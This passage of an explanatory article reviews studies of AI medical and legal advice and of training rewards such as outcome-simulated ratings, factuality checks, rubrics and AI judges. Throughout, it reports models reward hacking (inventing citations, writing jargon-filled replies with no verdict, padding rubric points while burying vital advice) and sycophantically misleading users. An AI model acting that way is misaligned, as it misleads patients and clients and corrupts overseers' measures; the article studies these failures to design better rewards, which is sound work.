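The models caused some of the failures themselves. Even with the full description, they recommended the right course of action only 56.3% of the time on average. When two participants sent very similar messages describing symptoms of bleeding around the brain, the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. In another conversation, a model suggested calling an incomplete American phone number and then Australia's emergency line, although all the participants lived in the UK. In two of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, a model started with a correct suggestion and added wrong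 ones after the participant gave more details.

Other failures came from how participants and models communicated. In 16 of those 30 conversations, the participant's first message left out necessary information, and only seven of those 16 participants mentioned further symptoms later. Participants also had trouble picking out the good suggestions. The models named an average of 2.2 possible conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Participants' final lists were only slightly better, with 39% of the listed conditions correct. One participant explained a choice by saying "the AI seemed pretty confident".

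The participants can't fairly be blamed for everything they left out. Doctors don't expect patients to know which symptoms matter, so they ask. A reward based on exam questions does little to teach a model to ask, because those questions already contain the relevant facts. Bean and colleagues did not study how the models were trained, so this is only a possible explanation.

Examination scores were a poor guide to the trial's results. On questions about the same conditions, models sometimes scored above 80% while participants using them scored below 20%. Simulated patients, played by another language model, did better than the real participants, and their results only weakly predicted the participants' results. A developer who trains or tests a medical assistant on simulated patients may therefore overestimate how much it helps. The models in the trial date from 2024, and only another trial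 with real people could show whether newer ones ask better questions.

### Legal advice, and the gap in finance

In the largest recent audit of legal advice, *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice*, Escher, Elliott and colleagues (2026) collected 65 American court decisions about people who had practised law without a licence. They turned each decision into a conversation in which a user describes the original victim's situation and asks for help, such as a drafted document or a recommendation. They ran these conversations with 23 models released between 2023 and 2026. Unlike the medical trial, the audit did not measure how often the advice was right.

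In 58.4% of their responses, the models gave legal advice, which means they did work that courts reserve for lawyers, such as applying the law to the user's own case. This figure doesn't measure how accurate the advice was. Newer models gave legal advice more often and were less likely to suggest seeing a lawyer.

The developers' stated aims may explain part of this change. In its 2023 written principles, Anthropic told its models to avoid the impression of giving specific legal advice and to suggest a lawyer. In the 2026 version, it instead compares the assistant to a frank friend with a lawyer's knowledge. Claude Haiku 4.5, released before this revision, gave far less legal advice than Claude Fable 5, released after it. The two models differ in many other ways, including size, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the principles or of any reward based on them.

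To assess quality, Escher and colleagues had four lawyers each read ten conversations in their own field. The lawyers found many examples of incomplete, misleading and dangerous advice. They were more worried about the assistants' failure to ask for essential facts than about invented cases, the error that lawyers most often complain about. In immigration cases, this failure led to confused lists of options, some of which could have brought a migrant to the attention of deportation officials. The assistants also sometimes asked for sensitive details they didn't need. Forty conversations can show what kinds of errors occur but not how common they are, and the researchers acknowledge that it is unclear whether chatbots leave people better or worse off than having no help.

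Sycophancy in law can be harder to spot than agreement with a false claim. *DLawBench* (2026) simulates legal consultations and compares the models' advice with court records of the case. Some models accepted the client's account and built a legal argument on it without checking whether it was accurate. Suppose a tenant says his landlord broke the lease. An assistant could cite the right statutes and explain them correctly, yet leave him with a hopeless case because it never asked what the lease said.

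The leading models of late 2025 differed considerably in how they handled questions with plainly false premises. *IslamicLegalBench* (2026) includes 51 questions that assume something untrue about Islamic law. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro challenged 92% of the premises, while GPT-5 and Grok 4 accepted between 18% and 25%. Weaker models accepted more, which the researchers attribute partly to those models' poor knowledge of the subject. A model can't correct a mistake it doesn't recognise, so a high acceptance rate alone is not evidence that a reward taught the model to agree.

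Models may also rely too heavily on legal documents. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,127 multiple-choice questions about how European Union laws repeal, extend or correct one another. The researchers supplied the relevant documents but altered some, for example by changing the date a law took effect. The instructions allowed the models to disregard material that seemed misleading. The models still relied too heavily on the false text, and larger models did so more than smaller ones. Molfetta and colleagues suggest that models that are better at following instructions can also be worse at resisting false authority.

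They also report that reliable sources helped models more in medicine than in law. The comparison favours medicine because the medical sources were passages another model had generated to support each question, while the legal sources were the original legislation.

None of these studies measured the accuracy of financial advice. The closest cases are the bankruptcies and foreclosures in the audit by Escher and colleagues, but these test knowledge of debt law, not advice on whether to refinance a loan or how to invest savings. Error rates for medical and legal advice don't show how accurate financial advice is. Investment advice also needs a different kind of test. Because returns depend partly on luck, an expert would have to judge the advice on what was known when the assistant gave it.

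### Paying only for the right medical answer

To find out what a reward does, researchers have to train the same model with different rewards. Such experiments are rare in medicine, law and finance. The medical errors of the warm models described earlier, for instance, came from changes to the training examples, not from a reward.

Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *MedAgent-R1*, compared two rewards for training a 7-billion-parameter model that searches medical guidelines, drug databases and research abstracts. The model must list its evidence, with a citation for each claim, before it answers. The researchers first fine-tuned it on 38,000 examples with correct answers and well-supported claims. They then trained two versions of the fine-tuned model, one with a reward for the correct final answer alone and the other with a reward that also depended on the citations.

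A claim counted as fabricated if it had no citation or if the passage it cited did not support it, so a claim counted as fabricated may still be true. Physicians also listed the evidence that a good answer to each of 800 questions should contain, and the models were scored on how well their claims matched those lists. The last column of the table shows safety scores on HealthBench, a set of health conversations graded against physicians' criteria.

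| Training | Correct answers | Fabricated claims | Match with physicians' evidence (0–100) | Safety (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 69.6% | 16.5% | 65.1 | 50.5 |
| Reward for the correct answer only | 74.6% | 31.8% | 58.7 | 51.3 |
| Reward for the correct answer and its support | 75.1% | 4.7% | 82.6 | 64.5 |

Rewarding only the answer made the model's answers more accurate but its explanations less reliable. In one case, both reward-trained versions recommended the same suitable pair of drugs for a 62-year-old man with diabetes and a previous heart attack. The version rewarded only for answers added, without a citation, that one of the drugs had reduced major cardiovascular events by 38% in a trial. The trial had found a 14% reduction in those events and a 38% reduction in cardiovascular deaths. A doctor who believed the explanation would overestimate the drug's benefit.

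To check whether the models used the passages they retrieved, the researchers replaced those passages with irrelevant ones. Accuracy fell by 16.6 points in the version rewarded for both answers and support, but by only 5.2 points in the version rewarded for answers alone. The second version was evidently answering largely from what it had learned in training and citing passages it made little use of.

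The average score alone would have hidden a drop in factual support. GPT-5.5 graded the explanations on five qualities. When the model was trained only for correct answers, the average rose from 3.42 to 3.65 out of 5, but the score for factual support fell from 3.25 to 2.82.

The reward that repaired this works as a gate. A separate language model estimates, for each claim, the probability that the cited passage supports it. If every claim scores above 0.7, the support score $f$ is the average of these estimates. If any claim falls short, $f$ is −0.5. With $c$ equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the main part of the reward is

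$$R=c\cdot\mathbf{1}[f>0]+0.5f$$

where $\mathbf{1}[f>0]$ is 1 if $f$ is positive and 0 otherwise. Smaller terms reward relevant searches and discourage excessive ones.

Suppose the model answers a question correctly and each of its claims has a support estimate of 0.9. It earns $1+0.45=1.45$ points. If it adds one unsupported claim, it loses the credit for the correct answer and earns −0.25. A wrong answer with well-supported claims earns 0.45, which is more than a correct answer with one unsupported claim. Despite this, the share of correct answers stayed at about 75%.

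The gate mattered. When the researchers removed it but still added points for support, 12.8% of claims were fabricated. When they removed the points too, 28.5% were. Doubling the weight on support slightly improved the match with the physicians' evidence, but the model began to hedge and its accuracy fell by about a point.

Part of the improvement comes from the design, because the reward and the test both check whether citations support claims. To reduce this problem, the researchers used a different model for the test. Two physicians also checked 300 claims and found a similar gap. They found fabrication in 29.9% of claims from the version rewarded for answers alone and in 5.2% of claims from the other version. The safety gain is stronger evidence because the reward did not measure safety directly, although GPT-5.5 graded safety too. The pattern was almost the same in a model with 14 billion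 parameters, but nobody has tested for it in a model as large as the leading assistants.

This is good evidence that a reward can cause a particular fault, but the reward was verifiable, not based on approval. It scored the final answer correctly and ignored the explanation, so it did nothing to keep the explanation honest. The patient with two medicines might get a correct "don't take them together" with an invented reason, which could lead him to the wrong conclusion about a third medicine.

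### Paying for text that looks like a lawyer's

In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) deliberately used a bad reward. They trained Qwen3-8B on yes-or-no legal questions and scored its answers on number of citations, amount of legal jargon and length, but not on correctness. They instructed the model to end its response with "Answer: Yes" or "Answer: No".

On 320 test questions, accuracy fell from 0.500 to 0.072. Guessing would be right about half the time, so worse legal knowledge alone can't explain a score that low. The following breakdown is based on the researchers' figures for how often the model answered and how often those answers were right.

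| | Correct verdict | Wrong verdict | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50.0% | 40.0% | 10.0% |
| After training | 7.2% | 3.7% | 89.1% |

Wrong verdicts became rarer, so the whole fall in accuracy came from missing verdicts. Under a rule that deducts a point for each error, the average score would have dropped only from 0.10 to about 0.03, because such a rule scores a missing verdict the same as "I don't know". But a client who reads "I don't know" can tell that he needs to ask someone else, whereas he may mistake a page of citations and jargon without a conclusion for advice.

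Much of the effect probably comes from a limit on length. The model could write at most 256 tokens, but the reward for length kept rising until about 308 words, which don't fit in that limit. Replies averaged 250 tokens in the second half of training, so many must have been cut off before reaching the verdict. Sahoo and Shenk acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the limit from that of a learned reluctance to commit, and that a test with a higher limit would.

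They also offer a proof that never giving a verdict is the best policy under their reward, but it shows only that a long reply without a verdict scores better than a short one with a verdict. If there is room, adding "Answer: Yes" to the end of the long reply doesn't lower its score. It would be more accurate to say that the reward neither favors nor penalizes verdicts, and that replies leave them out because of the length limit.

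It is also unclear from the experiment whether the model's legal reasoning changed. After training, the model was right in 65.7% of the cases where it gave a verdict, up from 55.6%, but this is based on only about 35 answers. On a smaller set of questions, it gave five verdicts and got one right. The researchers trained one model once, with one choice of weights.

No sensible developer would use this reward alone, but it exaggerates a real preference, since raters tend to favour longer answers. In the experiment, a bare "Answer: Yes" scored about −1.1, while the typical reply late in training scored about 1.0. A bonus for correctness would therefore have to exceed two points for a short correct answer to score as high as a long evasive one.

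Checking the format of the citations would not have helped. The researchers found 12 case names in one set of 84 replies, and all of them passed an automatic format check. One, "Boxx v. Long", appeared five times. Some of the others resembled real cases, but only a search of a case-law database could establish which were genuine. Sahoo and Shenk recommend rewarding only citations that such a search confirms. A model would then get no reward for inventing cases, but it could still earn points by citing a real case that doesn't support its claim. The medical reward needed a separate check for this fault.

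## Can something better than instant approval serve as the reward?

Several replacements have beaten instant approval in experiments, but each can also reward bad advice. Training on ratings based on a simulated outcome made an AI shop assistant more honest. A reward based on checking answers against web pages cut false claims in long answers by about 40%, although an independent team tested five other factuality methods and found almost no gain. Rubrics written by experts can check for missing information, but some models trained on rubrics buried the most important advice. AI judges are cheap and have no personal stake in an answer, but rewarding a model for scoring well with a general judge slightly increased errors in long answers.

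### Rating advice after the outcome

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) delays the customer's rating of a shopping assistant until the customer has learned the outcome of their decision. A language model plays the customer, talks to the assistant and decides whether to buy. The same language model also serves as a world model, which describes what happened, for example whether the television has the resolution the customer needed. The simulated customer then compares two such experiences and chooses the better one. The developer trains the assistant on these choices in the usual way.

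The delay matters because a rating given at the end of a conversation is partly a prediction. Let $u(s)$ be the value of an outcome $s$ to the user. The two kinds of rating estimate

$$V_{\text{now}}=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim b}[u(s)],\qquad V_{\text{later}}=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim w}[u(s)]$$

where $b$ is what the user believes after the conversation and $w$ is the world model's prediction. The assistant can raise $V_{\text{now}}$ by making the user too optimistic. It can't raise $V_{\text{later}}$ that way, because the world model does not see the conversation.

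Suppose the patient with two medicines values taking both safely at 1, being harmed at −1, and taking only one at 0.5. A false reassurance leaves him 95% sure that he is safe, so he values it at 0.9 and prefers it to a warning, which he values at 0.5. If the world model estimates the risk of harm at 40%, the reassurance is worth only 0.2, less than the warning.

Liang and colleagues tested the method on 200 people who made imaginary purchases. Half used an assistant trained on immediate ratings, and the other half used one trained on simulated outcomes. Participants rated the service, learned whether anything they had bought met their requirement, and then rated the service again. Buyers could then keep or return the product, and the researchers used that choice to measure regret. "Benefit" in the table is −1 for a product that fails the requirement, 0 for no purchase, and up to 1 for a suitable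 product at the lowest available price.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The improvement partly carried over to other tasks, although the training covered only shopping. On a set of hallucination tests, the original model averaged 0.44, the version trained on immediate ratings 0.43, and the version trained on simulated outcomes 0.50.

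The world model doesn't have to be very good. When Liang and colleagues used the small assistant's own underlying model to simulate outcomes, the average benefit in simulation was 0.12, compared with 0.18 for the larger world model and −0.71 for immediate ratings. But outcomes are easy to predict in a shop, because a product either has the feature or lacks it. A world model that doesn't account for a drug interaction will predict that the patient is fine, and training will then favour reassuring the patient.

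Rare harms cause another problem. If the true risk to the patient is 10% instead of 40%, the reassurance is worth 0.8 on his scale, which is again higher than the warning. The warning would score higher only if he valued the harm below −4, and a rating scale that stops at "very dissatisfied" can't record a value that low. A developer would have to add the severity of the harm to the reward separately.

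### Checking claims against sources

A factuality reward doesn't depend on anyone's satisfaction. The usual procedure splits an answer into separate claims, searches for documents about each one, and has a language model decide whether the documents support it. If $F$ of the $T$ claims have support, the answer's precision is $F/T$.

Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) were early users of this approach in *FLAME*. They found that ordinary fine-tuning and preference training often made models state more falsehoods, partly because the training texts contained facts the models did not know. For factual questions, they therefore fine-tuned the model on its own answers, then used direct preference optimisation to favour those with higher precision.

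Precision alone rewards saying less, since an answer with one true claim scores 100% and an answer with nine true claims and one false one scores 90%. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, tried to prevent this with the reward

$$R=\frac{F}{T+1}+\lambda\ln(1+F)+\mu\,\mathbf{1}[\text{better than the original model's answer}]$$

in which the second term pays for detail, and the third adds $\mu$ points if an AI judge prefers the answer to one from the original model. The 1 in the first denominator also helps. It gives the single-claim answer a score of 0.50 and the ten-claim answer 0.82.

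This creates the opposite incentive, because adding ten true but irrelevant facts would raise the longer answer's first term from 0.82 to 0.90. In an early experiment, a model asked who Leon Wildes was answered that he was an immigration attorney, then gave many correct facts about immigration law. The table shows how the reward's parts affected Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, averaged over six sets of questions. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which an AI judge preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

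| Reward | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and comparison with the original | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

The second reward produced the best factuality figures, but the judge rated its answers the worst. Adding the comparison instead lowered precision only slightly and kept the answers relevant.

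*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) used a simpler rule. An answer earns 1 if nothing in it contradicts the retrieved documents and 0 otherwise. For Qwen3-8B, the share of false claims in long answers fell from 61.9% to 37.5%. In biographies, the number of claims per answer fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6, so the model had mostly dropped false ones.

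This rule gives no credit for including a true claim, so only the KL penalty keeps the model informative. With a weak penalty, the model learned to write very short, uninformative answers. This should happen less easily in the ideal solution described earlier, because all error-free answers receive the same reward and training therefore leaves their relative proportions unchanged. If 90% of the base policy's answers are long, and 36% of the long answers and 95% of the short ones are error-free, then 77% of answers would still be long even under unlimited optimisation pressure. But real training only approximates this solution, and a short answer is an easy way to earn the full reward.

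*Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a way to discourage brevity. A language model compares each long answer with a reference and deducts points if the answer gives little information. This again rewards the model being trained for adding detail, so the accuracy check has to be strong enough to balance that incentive.

Checkers also make errors, and the kind of error depends on the reward rule. A reward that requires support penalises true claims when the search finds no evidence for them, which might discourage a correct warning to a patient about a rare drug interaction. A reward that penalises only contradictions lets through an invented drug interaction that no retrieved page mentions, and it might also permit a false reassurance.

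### Do the gains hold up?

In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) rebuilt five factuality methods, including FLAME and the reward by Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, but not the contradiction rule. They could not fully reproduce the results of any of the five. FLAME again improved accuracy, but the finding that it did so without reducing helpfulness did not replicate. FLAME won 37.7% of comparisons against a conventionally trained model, compared with 51.2% in the original work.

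The researchers then trained the same 8-billion-parameter model with each method and gave all the versions the same tests. No method substantially improved on the untrained model. One method had the highest precision on biographies because it typically answered in one short sentence, with an average of 0.4 supported claims. Another method rewarded true but irrelevant claims, and filtering out such claims lowered precision by 4 to 15 points for every method that wrote long answers.

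These results don't refute the original experiments, because Amatya and colleagues had smaller training budgets and gave the method by Chen, Kulikov and colleagues only a tenth of the original optimisation. The tests were also imperfect. Two of the researchers checked 300 claims by hand, and where they agreed on the verdict, the automatic scorer was correct on 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected. Even so, a developer should not assume a published factuality reward works until it has been independently tested, and should count relevant true claims as well as false ones.

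### Physicians' criteria as a score

A rubric lists what a good answer to a particular question should contain or avoid. It can therefore penalise a missing warning, which a check of the answer's claims would overlook. The best-known example in medicine is HealthBench, OpenAI's set of 5,000 health conversations, developed with 262 physicians across 60 countries, according to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025). Each conversation has its own criteria. A language model decides which ones an answer meets, and the score is

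$$R=\max\left(0,\ \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i}\right)$$

where $s_i$ is 1 if criterion $i$ applies to the answer and 0 if it doesn't, and $w_i$ is its number of points, which is negative for faults.

The same survey reports that leading models doubled their average scores within a year, but their worst-case performance was a third lower. They also remained unreliable at handling emergencies and asking for missing context. More recently, GPT-6 Luna scored much higher on the consensus criteria than on the full set. *RubricsTree* (2026) explains that the consensus criteria are those on which physicians strongly agreed, such as referring emergencies and responding appropriately under uncertainty. The model's score of 48.2 on the full set means it earned about half the available points, not that half its advice was wrong.

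Developers can use the same score as a reward. *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning* (2025) did so with HealthBench's own rubrics, using the model being trained as the grader. Writing criteria for every question is expensive, so *Health-SCORE* (2026) selects relevant criteria from a reusable set. Models trained with these reusable criteria did about as well on HealthBench as models trained on its question-specific rubrics, and also improved on a second medical benchmark with different criteria.

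These gains are hard to interpret because both the reward and the test were rubrics. A model can earn more points without becoming a better adviser. Suppose the rubric for the patient's question gives 7 points for telling him not to take the medicines together, 5 for explaining what to do if he already has, 4 for listing symptoms to watch for and 4 for asking what else he takes. An answer that does everything except warn him scores 65%. One that gives only the warning and the explanation of what to do if he has already taken both scores 60%.

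### When more points mean worse advice

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found this kind of substitution in practice. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics, then measured coverage, the usual HealthBench score, and appropriateness, the score on HealthBench's physician consensus criteria, which were kept out of training.

| Qwen3-4B | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
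| Before this training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Trained on summed criteria | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Trained on grouped criteria | 35.0 | 36.8 |

After training on summed criteria, the model answered "My baby has a fever" with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case, one of which required that the referral not be buried in verbose text. Shortening answers by 42% did not restore appropriateness, so length was not the whole problem.

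The researchers measured the incentive before any training by editing the model's answers to 300 cases and recording how the reward changed. Naming an extra medical item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9.

The remedy was to sort the criteria into two to five groups and award a group's points only if the answer meets every criterion in it. Each group also has a failure condition, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels its points. If the patient's rubric groups the warning with the advice on what to do after taking both medicines, the score of the answer without a warning falls from 65% to 40%, while the other answer stays at 60%. In the experiment, grouping improved both scores but left appropriateness well below its starting level. The untrained model's high appropriateness score came partly from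 conservative answers that met few of the detailed requirements.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* that 90.2% of the weight in the rubrics they studied went to criteria that rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Only 8.6% went to checking correctness or penalising faults. Rubric writers can list the facts an answer should include much more easily than all the ways it could mislead.

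Researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics, using GPT-OSS-120B as a strong grader, and compared it with the original. When three leading models judged the answers by the rubrics, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubrics, the same judges preferred the original on 78.4% of prompts. On seven-point scales, the trained model scored 1.07 points higher than the original for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

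With a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, the share of newly earned credit that all three stronger judges rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

Both studies used AI judges for these comparisons, so neither shows that doctors would prefer the original answers. But the two explanations are compatible: summing scores lets a model make up for missing the vital point by covering minor ones, and without penalties, it can add errors without lowering its score. A medical rubric needs to guard against both problems, and it also needs a separate check that the claims are true, such as the citation check in MedAgent-R1.

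### AI judges with written principles

Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic published in 2022, uses a fixed set of principles for all questions, whereas a rubric applies to only one. A language model uses the principles to choose between answers, and the developer trains a reward model on those choices. One principle might be to prefer the answer that corrects a dangerous false belief, even if the user would rather not hear the correction.

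An independent judge doesn't want to win a quarrel or hope that two medicines are safe together, as a user might. But it still has to recognise errors in the advice, and it may prefer other qualities to accuracy.

Chen, Asai and colleagues tested a general AI judge, which rated overall quality from 0 to 10, as a reward alongside their factuality rules. After training on the judge's ratings, Qwen3-8B's share of false claims in long answers rose from 61.9% to 65.4%, while its error rate on short questions fell slightly, from 60.6% to 58.4%. In one example, correcting a factual error raised the rating by only 0.1 points, and the researchers concluded that the ratings depended more on detailed coverage than on accuracy. The judge had no principle that put truth first, so the experiment shows a weakness of general quality ratings rather than of every set of principles.

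Graders don't always follow a clear written rule. Mahmoud and colleagues told their graders to fail a criterion if an answer missed any part of it. The most common grading error, at 32.9% of the cases they analysed, was accepting an answer that met only one part of a two-part criterion. For example, a grader could credit an answer for "warns against the combination and explains why" when the answer only discusses how the medicines work.

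Different judges can also reach opposite verdicts. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* compared models before and after rubric training on science questions, using two judges that were not given rubrics. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the model from before rubric training in 1.2% of pairs, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred it in 90.3%. A model will learn to give the answers preferred by whichever judge the developer picks. Using several judges from different companies would expose such disagreements, but it would not catch an error they all share.

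### Helping people find the errors

A developer can also keep human raters and help them. In assisted rating, a model writes a critique of each answer, which the rater reads before scoring the answer. For the patient's question, the critique might point out that the answer doesn't mention that both medicines thin the blood. A contractor without medical training may not know that they do, but could look it up in a minute or two.

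*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) found that people who read model-written critiques reliably identified more flaws in all three kinds of answers tested. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) extended the idea to programming and reported that specially trained critic models could find bugs in real-world data. It also described ordinary assistants such as ChatGPT as having significant potential to help raters.

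Both results predate current models, and raters who find more flaws don't necessarily give better scores. If critics also raise many false alarms, raters may come to prefer vague answers that offer little to criticise. A programmer can test a critic's complaint by running the code, but a rater of legal or medical advice has to look for a source. The critic may also lack knowledge of the same facts as the model. According to the 2022 work, critiques help only if a model can explain to people the flaws it can detect. A useful test would plant errors in some medical answers, include others with no errors, and compare the scores raters give with and without critiques.

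### Would users leave an assistant that corrects them?

A company may object that an honest assistant will lose customers to a more flattering one, and some evidence supports this. Cheng and colleagues found that people were more willing to return to a model that affirmed them, and OpenAI's test users liked the sycophantic GPT-4o update.

The shopping study is the best available evidence on how satisfaction changes once people know the outcome. Customers rated the more honest assistant 0.05 points lower than the misleading one on a five-point scale before they knew the outcome, and 1.06 points higher afterwards. Suppose a share $q$ of customers find out how their purchase turned out and the rest keep their first opinion. The misleading assistant's average rating is then $3.74-1.09q$ and the honest one's is $3.69+0.02q$, so the honest assistant's average is higher if more than about 4.5% of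 customers find out.

That calculation may be too favourable to honesty. In Liang and colleagues' simulations with a different model, average satisfaction on a scale from −1 to 1 was 0.97 after training on immediate ratings but 0.41 after training on simulated outcomes. The participants also didn't start out hoping that a particular television would suit them, whereas the patient hopes to hear that his medicines are safe. The study measured satisfaction with imaginary purchases and didn't measure whether anyone came back.

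But more accurate answers need not be less appealing. Under the contradiction rule used by Chen, Asai and colleagues, Qwen3-8B made far fewer false claims, while its win rate on a general test of answer quality fell only slightly, from 54.7% to 53.9%. An AI judge scored that test, so its results are only a rough guide to what customers want.

The commercial risk is greatest where users rarely learn that the advice was bad. A diner soon finds out that a recommended restaurant is closed, but someone who signed a weak contract may never discover that better terms were available. In such cases honesty does little to improve a company's ratings, so the company would need another reason to pay for it, such as liability, regulation or outside testing.

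### Advice with no agreed answer: a legal settlement

Some advice has no correct verdict to reward. Consider a woman who is suing her former employer and has an offer of $60,000 to settle. If she goes to trial and wins, she will receive $200,000. The trial will cost her $30,000 whether she wins or loses. With a chance $p$ of winning, a trial is worth on average

$$200{,}000\,p-30{,}000$$

which exceeds the offer if $p$ is above 45%. One competent lawyer may put her chances at 35% and another at 55%, which makes a trial worth $40,000 or $80,000. Even at 55%, she might sensibly settle, because she would face a 45% risk of ending up $30,000 poorer.

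If a user tells an assistant that she wants her day in court, a reward for instant approval favours telling her to fight the case. Penalising agreement would not help much, because fighting may be a reasonable choice and there is no false belief to correct.

Ratings given after the real outcome would be biased in a different way. A client who settles has the money and never learns what a court would have awarded. Of the clients who go to trial with a 55% chance of winning, 45% lose and may blame the advice. Using these ratings as the reward would therefore probably push the assistant towards recommending settlement, even when a trial is the better bet. A simulation could show the rater many possible results of both choices, but it would require a sound estimate of $p$ and some information about how much risk the client can bear. Liang and colleagues' results are a poor guide here because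 their simulated customers had a definite requirement to meet.

Checking claims against sources would work for parts of the answer, such as the deadline for accepting, any legal limit on damages and the rules on who pays costs. It couldn't determine whether to accept. An answer might also pass the check if it describes the $200,000 award accurately but leaves out the $30,000 in costs.

A rubric suits the case best, because lawyers who disagree about the verdict can still agree on what good advice includes. HealthBench's consensus criteria use the same idea when they reward an appropriate response to uncertainty. Mahmoud and colleagues mention existing expert rubrics for professional work in law and finance, so the approach is not confined to medicine. For this client, lawyers could require the assistant to

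- ask about the deadline, her costs and whether the employer could pay an award,
- give a range for her chances and say what it depends on,
- work out the 45% threshold and explain the risk of losing,
- leave the choice to her and recommend that a lawyer review the offer before the deadline.

The criteria on costs, chances and risk should form one group, so that a long account of court procedure can't make up for a missing cost. The rubric should also deduct points for promising a win or hiding the case for the other choice. A separate check would cover the legal claims. An AI judge could apply the criteria if lawyers regularly audited a sample of its decisions. None of the experiments above trained a model on settlement advice, so this design still needs a test in which lawyers who haven't seen the rubric judge the answers.
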